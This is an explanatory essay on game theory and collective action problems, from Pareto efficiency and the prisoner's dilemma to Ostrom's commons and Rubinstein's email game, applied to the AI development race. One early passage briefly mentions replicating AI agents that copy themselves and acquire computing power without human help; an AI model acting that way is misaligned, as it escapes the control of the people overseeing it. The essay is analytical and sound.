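# Why Intelligent Agents Miss Outcomes They All Prefer, and What This Means for Governing Advanced AI

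## The Pareto frontier and the ways a group can miss it

A coordination failure, in the broad sense, occurs when a group ends up worse off than it had to be because of how its members' choices interact. Examples include arms races, overfishing, long strikes and most wars. The members need not be foolish or badly informed. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, explains that intelligent agents who act rationally can still produce outcomes that none of them wants. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the terms for analyzing these cases.

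In AI governance, these ideas apply to the race to build advanced AI. Developers and states may each push ahead regardless of safety, even if they all agree that this risks catastrophe, as the *Game Theory* chapter of the same textbook points out. The ideas also apply to replicating AI systems, which are AI agents that can set up working copies of themselves and obtain the computing power to run them without human help.

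### Efficiency and equilibrium

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Both prefer two caps to one, and any cap to none. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep their cap or hand it over. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are as follows, with Bill's first in each cell.

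| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one member of a named group better off and none worse off. If both players are keeping their caps, a swap is a Pareto improvement because each goes from 1 to 2. Once they have swapped, no further Pareto improvement is possible, because every other cell leaves Bill or Rose with less. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible, and economists call these outcomes efficient. Three of the four cells in the table are efficient, including the two in which one player ends up with both caps, so efficiency rules out waste but not gross unfairness.

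A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If she keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is Bill's dominant strategy, meaning it is best for him whatever Rose does, and the same holds for her. So both keep, and that is the game's only equilibrium.

On a graph with Bill's payoff on the horizontal axis and Rose's on the vertical, the frontier runs from (0, 3) down through the swap at (2, 2) to (3, 0). The equilibrium at (1, 1) lies inside the frontier, below and to the left of the swap. Both players would prefer the swap, but neither can get there alone. If only Bill changes his choice, the outcome moves to (0, 3) and he is worse off, and if only Rose changes hers, it moves to (3, 0) and she is worse off.

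A coordination failure is an outcome in which a group ends up off its own Pareto frontier because of how its members' choices interact. Usage varies, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls any such outcome "conflict" if the agents' goals partly differ, whether it is a war or a depleted fishery, and "miscoordination" if the agents share a goal.

The words "its own" in that definition mean that a claim that some arrangement is efficient is incomplete until it names the group. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, a prosecutor offers each of two bank robbers a deal for confessing. Both confess, though both would have done better by staying silent. That is a failure for the two robbers, but for a group that includes the bank's depositors, silence would hardly have been an improvement, and the prosecutor designed the offer to prevent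 it. Similarly, firms in a cartel can reach their own frontier by agreeing to keep prices high at their customers' expense, which is why competition law tries to stop them. Software may be able to do the same without the firms meeting. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins in duopolies rose by 28%, according to research that Hammond and colleagues describe.

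### Four games

The cap exchange is a prisoner's dilemma: a game in which defecting (here, keeping) is best whatever the other does, though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Nobody in it is confused, and nobody hides anything. What Bill and Rose lack is a way to make a promise stick. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they seem to have seen it as a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. (John Nash replied that a single round and a long series are different games, and repeated play does open other possibilities.)

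Some critics regard the prisoner's dilemma as a poor model of cooperation because cooperation in it is not an equilibrium and the "problem" has no solution. They prefer the stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. In the fable, which comes from Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

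| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The frontier consists of one point, (4, 4), which both hunters prefer. A hunter who is sure the partner will hunt stag has no reason to switch to hare, but one who is unsure may take the certain 3. With these payoffs, hare is the better bet if the partner is equally likely to choose either, a property game theorists call risk dominance. Even well-meaning hunters can therefore miss the frontier if they mistrust each other.

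In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Every cell except the crash is efficient. Unlike mutual keeping for Bill and Rose, the crash is not an equilibrium, since either driver would have gained by swerving. It happens because each driver wants the other to swerve and tries to appear certain to go straight. If both commit to going straight before either learns of the other's commitment, they collide. There is also an equilibrium in which each driver chooses at random and goes straight one time in three. The drivers then crash in one round out of nine and average about 2.67 each, less than the 3 that both would get by always swerving.

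The last of the four has the dated name "battle of the sexes". A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a football match.

| | Other goes to concert | Other goes to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Go to match | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both ways of meeting are equilibria, and both are efficient. They differ only in who gets the better evening. If each person insists on their favourite, they spend the evening apart. Tossing a coin and sticking to the result would give each an average of 1.5, but only if both accept that a coin toss is the fair way to decide. The same problem arises when two firms would profit from a common technical standard but each wants its own, or when two parties make incompatible claims on a resource that could have been divided in several useful ways.

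### The benchmark: bargaining without cost

If the players in any of these games could negotiate for free, pay each other, and hold each other to the result, they would seem to have no reason to stop short of the frontier. The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic version of this idea in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He imagines a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land. One steer destroys a ton of crops a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. Crops sell at $1 a ton, so adding a third steer costs the farmer another $3 a year.

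Suppose the third steer in Coase's example would earn the cattle-raiser a profit of $2 (a figure added here). If the law makes him pay for crop damage, he gives up the steer, because he would have to pay $3 to earn $2. If the law does not make him pay, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the steer and the cattle-raiser will accept anything above $2, so he still gives it up. If the profit were $4, he would keep the steer under either rule. The law determines who pays whom, and so who is richer, but under both rules the herd is the size that makes the most of the land.

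The name "Coase theorem" came later. According to FindLaw, the essay comes closest to stating the theorem where Coase writes that the final result does not depend on the legal position if the pricing system works without cost, provided that the law has first defined who holds which rights. In the form most useful here, the claim is that parties who bargain without cost, know the relevant facts and can enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome. Coase treated enforcement as one of the costs, and his arithmetic assumes that both neighbours know the figures. He called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic" and listed what real deals require: finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that people keep to it.

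Coase's argument assumes that the two neighbours will eventually agree on a price. Any payment between $2 and $3 leaves both better off, but nothing in the example determines which payment they will choose. Coase said the price would depend on how shrewdly the two men bargained. He granted that a cattle-raiser might keep extra animals just to extract a bigger payment, but dismissed such manoeuvres as preliminaries that do not affect the final outcome. Yet two stubborn neighbours could each hold out for the whole $1 gain and go on losing crops for years.

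Still, the benchmark is useful for diagnosis. If costless, informed and enforceable bargaining leads to the frontier, then a group that is off the frontier must be there for a reason, and we can look for it. Six causes account for most cases.

- Agreements cannot be enforced. Bill and Rose may promise each other a swap and mean it when they say it, but each still does best by keeping the cap.
- The players mistrust each other, like the hunters who would both rather be hunting stag.
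- Information is private: one party knows something about its own strength, costs or intentions, and may gain by misreporting it. If the third steer is really worth $2.90 to its owner and the farmer takes that figure for a bluff, he may offer $2.20, and a worthwhile deal falls through.
- Promises about the future do not bind. In a commitment problem, an agreement that is good for all sides fails because one side will later want to break it and cannot bind itself now.
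- The players disagree over which efficient outcome to choose, as the couple do, and as the neighbours do over the last dollar.
- Selection removes those who hold back. Selection is the process by which variants that spread or survive better come to make up more of a population. If restraint costs a firm customers, restrained firms shrink, and in time the market consists of firms that never agreed to anything.

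Other papers sort the causes into broader categories. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) follows an established line in political science and divides them into information problems and commitment problems. That works well for two parties negotiating, but it has no natural place for selection, which changes who the parties are. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) sets out conditions for a prisoner's-dilemma trap, including a dominant strategy, an inefficient result and difficulty of enforcement, and argues that removing any one of them dissolves the trap. The argument holds for that trap, but it doesn't show that the group is then safe. Removing the dominant strategy may turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where mistrust can produce the same bad result.

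### Why better reasoning is not enough

Greater intelligence can fix some, but not all, of the failures that keep agents from reaching the frontier. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American rules for making way for ambulances, and another on Indian rules, which send drivers to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in bargaining: a seller's software offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's software ends negotiations after two, so they miss a deal that would have suited both. In *CooperBench* (2026), AI coding agents told each other their plans but still failed to keep their commitments or anticipate what their partners were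 doing, which the benchmark's creators attribute to gaps in capability. More capable agents should do better at all of this, and Hammond and colleagues expect that improvement for agents that share a goal.

They do not expect it where goals differ, and warn that conflict may get worse as capabilities improve. The six causes show why. A better reasoner who faces the cap table once still finds that keeping is the better choice, and finds it sooner. Keeping is dominant given only the player's own payoffs, so more insight into the other player doesn't change the choice. A hunter who reasons well still can't be sure what the partner will do, and a cattle-raiser who reasons well can bluff more convincingly. Better reasoning also doesn't stop a rival who cuts corners from taking a careful firm's customers. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* treats costly conflict between artificial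 general intelligences (AI systems with broad, human-level or greater abilities) as a real possibility because capability may not be enough to avoid it. Intelligent agents may invent better ways to monitor agreements or bind themselves, which would remove a cause of conflict and change the game they face.

One serious objection concerns copies. Suppose Bill knows that Rose reasons enough like him to make the same choice with probability *r*. If he gives, he can expect 2*r*. If he keeps, he can expect *r* + 3(1 − *r*), or 3 − 2*r*. Giving has the higher expected payoff when *r* exceeds three quarters. Defenders of this reasoning, which philosophers call evidential decision theory, conclude that near-identical agents should cooperate even in a single round. Their opponents reply that Bill's choice does not cause Rose's, and that he is better off keeping his cap whatever she does. The Stanford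 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides still have committed defenders after decades of argument. The situation is more likely to arise for AI systems than for people, because developers can copy software at will. But even if the evidential side is right, its argument supports cooperation only between players who closely resemble each other, so it would not help two brilliant agents with different designs.

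## Free riding and agreements that cannot be enforced

Bill and Rose fail to swap caps because neither can hold the other to a promise. In larger groups, the same inability to enforce promises leads to free riding, in which a member enjoys what the others provide without contributing. This can happen whenever a group cannot keep non-contributors from benefiting, as with a sea wall, clean air or a well-kept pasture.

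Economists often study free riding with a simple game. Ten players hold 1 unit each, and each decides whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. The pot triples, and all ten players share it equally, including those who put nothing in. Each contributed unit becomes 3 units, of which 0.3 returns to its giver and 2.7 goes to the other nine players.

If *m* of the other nine contribute, a player gets 0.3(*m* + 1) by contributing and 1 + 0.3*m* by keeping. Keeping is better by 0.7, whatever *m* is.

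| How many of the other nine contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

So all ten keep their units and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. If nine contribute and one doesn't, the defector gets 3.7 and the others get 2.7 instead of 3, a loss that each might barely notice. Even a small group of contributors is unstable. If four players contribute, they get 1.2 each, which is more than the 1 they would have if nobody did, but any one of them could get 1.9 by keeping their unit while the other three still contribute.

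### Group size and the commons

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people will not pursue their common interest unless the group is quite small, or unless coercion or some other device gives each of them a separate reason to act. This contradicted the assumption, once held by many political theorists, that people who share an interest will act together to further it.

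Players have less reason to contribute as the group grows. If the ten-player game had *n* players instead, a contributed unit would return 3/*n* to its giver. In a pair it would return 1.5, so each player would contribute without any prompting. With three players it would return exactly 1, and with a hundred it would return 0.03. Unequal shares can also make contributing worthwhile. If one of the ten players received half the pot, that player's own unit would return 1.5, so that player alone would contribute. The other nine would keep their units and each receive about 0.17 from the pot.

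However, this arithmetic assumes that players divide the pot, so that each share shrinks as the group grows, which isn't true of all benefits. If each contributed unit gave every member 0.3 regardless of group size, as a flood warning might, people would be no more tempted to keep their units in a group of a thousand than in a group of ten. Each contribution would do more total good in the larger group, and a few keen members might provide enough for everyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, argues that Olson was less pessimistic than people who quote him tend to suggest. He left open what intermediate groups would do, and defined them by how noticeable each member's actions are, not by the number of members.

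In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) applied similar reasoning to shared resources. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly +1 from selling it, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share the damage. He and the others therefore keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Taken literally, Hardin's figures don't produce a tragedy, because the gain of 1 cancels the loss of 1 for the group as a whole. The damage has to exceed the gain. For example, if an extra animal does damage worth 2 and ten herdsmen share it equally, its owner gains 1 and bears 0.2, so he comes out 0.8 ahead, while the group as a whole loses 1.

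Hardin was mainly concerned with population growth, but he also applied the argument to fisheries, national parks and pollution. He thought private property could protect land. For air and water, which nobody can easily fence, he wanted laws or taxes that make polluting more expensive than cleaning up. He called the general remedy "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". In the ten-player game, this could be a fine of more than 0.7 for keeping. Each player would then do best by contributing, and all ten would have reason to vote for the fine.

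But someone has to catch and fine the players who don't contribute. The enforcer bears the cost while everyone benefits, so each player would rather leave the work to another. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Because of it, a group that can't fund a sea wall may also be unable to fund a police force to make its members contribute.

### How repetition can enforce an agreement

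If the players will meet again, they may not need an outside enforcer, because each can punish the other by refusing to cooperate later. Suppose two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Let *d* be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. Impatience lowers *d*, and so does any chance that the game will end. A perfectly patient player who thinks each round has a 10% chance of being the last has a *d* of 0.9.

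Both players adopt a policy of permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A player who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*. Cooperation therefore holds if

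*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a weight of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14, but with a weight of 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. The threat is believable because once both players defect, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. The threshold would also be 0.5 for Bill and Rose if they had new caps to exchange every day, since (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

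This calculation assumes that the victim finds out about the cheating after one round. Suppose it takes *k* rounds instead, perhaps because payoffs arrive late or vary too much to reveal what the other player did. The cheater then collects 5 in each of *k* rounds before the punishment begins. After multiplying by (1 − *d*) as before, cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏ, or 5 − 4*d*ᵏ. Cooperation holds if this is no more than 3, which gives

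*d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before detection | Weight needed on the next round |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

For the agreement to hold, a would-be cheater must care about the round in which punishment starts at least half as much as the present round. A long delay before punishment can therefore undo an agreement even between quite patient players, and an AI developer that could hide its progress from its rivals would create such a delay.

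In the ten-player game, permanent retaliation means that everyone stops contributing as soon as one player stops. The required weight on future payoffs is (3.7 − 3)/(3.7 − 1), or about 0.26. With a hundred players it rises only to about 0.33, so a large group doesn't need especially patient members. Retaliation is difficult in a large group because one missing contribution among a hundred is hard to notice, which was Olson's point about noticeability. It also punishes the ninety-nine players who did nothing wrong, and a single mistaken accusation would end all contributions permanently.

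A known final round also undermines cooperation. Nobody can retaliate after it, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation can survive in a game that eventually ends, but only if the players always see a sufficient chance of another round.

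### The folk theorem

Permanent retaliation is only one of many policies that can sustain an equilibrium. In the game above, either player can secure at least 1 a round by always defecting. The folk theorem covers every pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce and that gives each player more than 1. For each such pair, there is an equilibrium that yields it if the players are patient enough, can observe each other's actions and have no fixed end in view.

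Repetition can sustain mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 a round. It can also sustain an arrangement in which one player always cooperates while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, so that the first averages 1.5 and the second 4. If the players give the next round a weight of 0.9 relative to the current one, the first player accepts this because refusing would bring permanent defection, worth only 1 a round. The players might also cooperate in one round out of ten and defect in the rest, averaging 1.2 each, and retaliate against anyone who departs from the pattern. And if each expects the other to defect in every round, both will do so however patient they are. Repetition can also help groups that outsiders would prefer to see fail, since a cartel can punish a member that cuts its prices just as herders can punish a neighbour who overgrazes.

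Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain. Suppose each player must choose between permanent retaliation and always defecting, and the weight is again 0.9. Their total payoffs are as follows.

| | Other cooperates until betrayed | Other always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate until betrayed | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| Always defect | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The players can now cooperate without an outside enforcer, if each has reason to expect the other to cooperate.

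### Ostrom's evidence

Ostrom accepted the logic of these models but objected to treating them as descriptions of every shared resource. Herders and fishers can often change the rules they face, unlike the jailed prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma. She also questioned the assumption that a government can simply impose the right outcome. In her version of Hardin's pasture, two herders get 10 each if both limit their herds and 0 each if neither does. If only one overgrazes, he gets 11 and the other gets −1. A fine of 2 for overgrazing would make restraint the better choice if the government never made mistakes.

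Ostrom then lets the government make errors. Suppose it fines an overgrazer with probability *y* and an innocent herder with probability *x*. Against a restrained neighbour, restraint is worth 10 − 2*x* and overgrazing 11 − 2*y*, so restraint is at least as good only if *y* exceeds *x* by at least one half. An inspector who judges each herder correctly 70% of the time fails this test, since 0.7 − 0.3 is 0.4, but a neighbour who sees the herd every day might pass it easily.

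In the Swiss village of Törbel, which the anthropologist Robert Netting studied, farmers own their fields privately but share the high summer pastures. In 1483 the villagers founded an association to regulate the shared land. A rule from 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. Buying land in the village does not give an outsider grazing rights. The rule is easy to check because herdsmen must already count each family's cows to work out its share of the cheese. The official who enforces it may keep half of the fines. Netting found the rule still in force, and the pastures have stayed productive for centuries.

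Farmers around Valencia, in Spain, are more tempted to cheat, because stealing water in a dry season may save a whole crop. In 1435, eighty-four farmers on two canals met to approve written rules for sharing the water. When water is low, farmers irrigate in a fixed order along the canal. Each may take what he needs, provided he wastes none, and a farmer who isn't ready misses his turn. The next farmer waits beside the canal, where he can see whether the one before him is cheating. Hired guards also patrol, and a court of officials elected by the farmers has met every Thursday for centuries to settle disputes.

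The books of fines from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system, show roughly how well farmers obeyed. They record 441 fines in 1443, about 200 of them for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that some 1,000 farmers each had about 25 chances to steal that year, which gives a recorded theft rate of 0.8%. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true rate were four times as high, it would be only about 3%. Most fines were no more than a few pennies.

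Ostrom proposed eight "design principles" that her long-lived cases have in common, because their detailed rules differ too much to explain their success.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. Rules on how much people may take fit local conditions and match what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
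4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to organize.
8. Larger systems have several layers of organization, such as one for each side canal and another for the whole river.

These principles help to explain how the villagers overcame the second-order problem. Monitoring was often a by-product of using the resource, and those who did more of it were rewarded with money from fines or with prestige. Through monitoring, they also learned whether others were obeying, which mattered because most people in Ostrom's account will follow a rule as long as most others do. Small penalties suit such people, since a heavy fine for breaking a rule in desperation may turn a usually loyal member against the system.

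This is very different from permanent retaliation, which Ostrom did not find in any case. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone stole wood from the common forest and knew that their neighbours were doing the same. Under a strategy of permanent retaliation, the first known theft would have ended cooperation. Instead, the villagers limited what they took, the inspectors kept quiet, and the forest survived.

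Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they cannot be used to estimate how often self-government succeeds. She said they show that it is feasible, and she called her principles speculative. The villages she studied also had stable populations without deep divisions, and people expected their grandchildren to inherit the land. Her later work, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world as evidence against the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do.

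Hardin moved partway towards her position. In a later essay, hosted by The Garrett Hardin Society, he wrote that, judging by his critics, his biggest mistake had been leaving out the word "unmanaged". He still thought an unmanaged commons was doomed. In a piece for Econlib, he argued that a single selfish user gains an advantage over the "angels", and that some of them then stop restraining themselves because they are losing out. Ostrom's monitors and small fines can stop that process early.

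### When a single win ends the game

Ostrom's villagers knew who belonged to the group, could easily watch each other, could start with mild penalties and expected to keep dealing with each other. They were not competing for a prize that could be won only once and never taken back, which is the kind of lead some people expect advanced AI to give its first developer.

Permanent retaliation deters cheating because it cuts the cheater's later payoff from 3 a round to 1. If the cheater is beyond the reach of retaliation and continues to get 3 a round, the required weight on future payoffs rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1. Any player who is at all impatient, or who sees any chance of the game ending, gives future payoffs less weight than that. If the cheater gets more than 3 a round, even a perfectly patient player does better by cheating.

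The prize therefore removes repeated dealing, at least from the decisive step onwards. If the players know which step is decisive, cooperation may unravel in the earlier steps too, as it does before a known final round. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, goes further, arguing that the conditions for cooperation through repetition already fail in AI development. That seems too strong as a general claim. Developers release one model after another against largely the same rivals, so they have some opportunity to reward restraint and punish cheating until one of them gains a lead that the others cannot reverse.

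The prize may affect the other conditions less directly. Group members may be just as easy to identify as before. Monitoring can still work, but it has to catch a cheater while there is still time to respond, so verification is central to any AI agreement. Mild first penalties lose most of their value because a player who needs to cheat only once will readily accept one.

One of Ostrom's examples comes close to this situation. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, a farmer who broke a dike could save his own crop but greatly harm everyone else's. The temptation was so strong that the villagers did not trust even the guards, and all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency passed. But only one harvest was at stake, and anyone who broke a dike would still have had to live among his neighbours the next year.

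## Mistrust when cooperation would pay

Once repetition turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. Players may still defect because they expect others to. How confident they must be in the other player's cooperation before cooperating themselves depends on the payoffs. In the repeated game above, where the next round had a weight of 0.9, players do better to cooperate if they see even a 6% chance that the other player will. With a weight of 0.6, the chance they need rises to 50%.

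The hunters need more confidence than that. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the partner does too and 0 if not, while a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 either way. If the partner chooses stag with probability *p*, choosing stag yields 4*p* on average, so it is at least as good as hare only if *p* is 0.75 or more.

A partner who is equally likely to choose either action falls well short of that, so hare is risk dominant. Cooperation can fail even when neither hunter suspects the other of bad intentions, because one may worry that the other is worried.

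The problem gets worse in larger groups. Suppose the hunt succeeds only if everyone cooperates, and each other member cooperates independently with probability 0.95.

| Other members | Chance that all of them cooperate | Reliability each would need for a 75% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 75% |
| 5 | 77% | 94.4% |
| 9 | 63% | 96.9% |
| 99 | 0.6% | 99.7% |

A hunter with five partners should therefore go after the stag, but one with nine should not. In the common-pot game, adding players weakened cooperation because each player got back a smaller share of their own contribution. Here every hunter still gets 4 if the hunt succeeds, but each added hunter is another person who might not cooperate. The calculation assumes that members decide independently. If all nine partners would respond to the same news in the same way, the chance that they all cooperate would stay at 95%.

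### The minimum-effort experiments

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested how groups handle this problem. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking. Each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. These are some of the payoffs.

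| Own effort | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | not possible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | not possible | not possible | $0.70 |

Nobody can gain by free riding in this game. If everyone else chooses 7, choosing 7 pays best. But one person who chooses 1 wastes everyone else's effort.

In the first round, choices varied widely. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort anyone in the group had chosen, and efforts soon fell. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing the lowest possible effort and earning about half of what they could have. The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, so that a high choice carried no risk, 84% immediately chose the highest effort, 7, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% dropped to the lowest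 effort within five rounds, despite their recent success.

Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two people played together throughout, 90% of pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Some of the difference is arithmetic. If players choose only between 7 and 1, 7 is the better choice when there is at least a 50% chance that nobody else picks 1. In a pair, the partner has to be 50% likely to pick 7, but in a group of 15, each of the other fourteen has to be about 95% likely to pick it.

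Group size can't be the whole explanation, though, because efforts showed no clear trend when the experimenters changed the pairings every round. Fixed partners could show each other by example that high effort was safe, and each could expect to benefit from this in later rounds.

Crawford explains the large groups' decline as a process of learning. If people meet in random pairs and choose between high and low effort, a few low choices do little harm, since most meetings still go well. But when the whole group plays together, the result depends on its least confident member, so a single low choice makes low effort the better option for everyone. He contrasts this with a version in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort. Groups of nine then stayed at or near their first-round median instead of falling to the lowest effort.

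### What restores coordination

Changing the payoffs so that cooperation requires less confidence in the partner can help. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants, who changed partners between rounds and could not communicate. The following results come from the games in which the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did, as in the 4/0/3 hunt.

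| Confidence needed in the partner | Participants | Share choosing stag in round eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 10 | 100% |
| 50% | 90 | 90% |
| 69% | 90 | 53% |
| 75% | 110 | 56% |
| 80% | 80 | 13% |

The 75% row has the same structure as the 4/0/3 hunt. Its sessions varied widely around the average. By the eighth round, everyone was hunting stag in some sessions and nobody was in others, so risk dominance is only a rough guide to what people will do. In a new experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, one game required only about 43% confidence, which made stag risk dominant, yet participants chose stag more than 90% of the time in one session and less than 20% in another.

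Communication can also help. In laboratory stag hunts, a written message from one player saying what they intend to do can produce a high rate of joint cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, senders usually promise to cooperate and then rarely do. Messages work better against mistrust than against free riding because a hunter who is certain that the partner will hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. But a player in the common-pot game who is certain that the other nine will contribute still gets more by keeping (3.7) than by contributing (3).

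But the message has to be credible. In the 4/0/3 hunt, someone who plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, so they gain nothing by lying. Suppose instead that a hare hunter earns 3.5 when the partner hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares. Stag hunters and hare hunters would then both want the partner to choose stag, so both might send the same message.

People can also reveal their expectations by paying to enter a game. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play a median-effort game, and the players coordinated on the efficient outcome. Someone who pays $1.20 to enter a game worth at most $1.30 must expect a payoff near the maximum, and everyone who sees the price can infer this. Members of rival groups also choose higher efforts if only the group with the higher minimum effort gets paid.

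### The electronic mail game

A further difficulty is that private messages that sometimes fail to arrive may not create common knowledge, even if the players exchange a great many. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement in a room where all the listeners can see each other comes close to creating it. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that the absence of common knowledge can change what rational players do.

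The following version uses the stag hunt's payoffs, with the names and starting probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. There is a stag in the forest with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi can see whether it is there. If there is no stag, hunting stag yields 0 and hunting hare still yields 3. If there is one, Lizzi's computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms receipt, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each hunter then sees how many messages her own computer has sent and chooses whether to hunt stag or hare.

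1. If Lizzi sees no stag, she hunts hare.
2. Suppose Joanna's computer has received nothing. Either there is no stag, which has probability 0.51, or there is one and the first message got lost, which has probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. The chance of a stag is now below 1%, so Joanna hunts hare.
3. Suppose Lizzi has seen a stag and her computer has sent one message, but no confirmation has come. Either her message got lost (1%) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case Joanna hunts hare, by step 2. Lizzi can be at most 49.7% confident in Joanna and needs 75%, so she hunts hare.
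4. Suppose Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation and received no answer. There is a 50.3% chance that the confirmation got lost, which would leave Lizzi in the position described in step 3, hunting hare. So Joanna hunts hare as well.
5. The same argument applies after two messages each, then three, and so on without limit.

On average, about a hundred messages go out before one gets lost. By then both hunters know that there is a stag, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens more levels. They still hunt hare, because whoever is waiting for the next confirmation thinks it slightly more likely that her own last message got lost than that the reply did, and so doubts what the other will do.

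In practice, most people would surely go after the stag long before the fiftieth confirmation. The proof requires both hunters to follow a very long chain of reasoning, and it depends on hare being risk dominant. If going after the stag required only 40% confidence, the 49.7% in step 3 would be enough, and the hunters could do so whenever the first message arrived.

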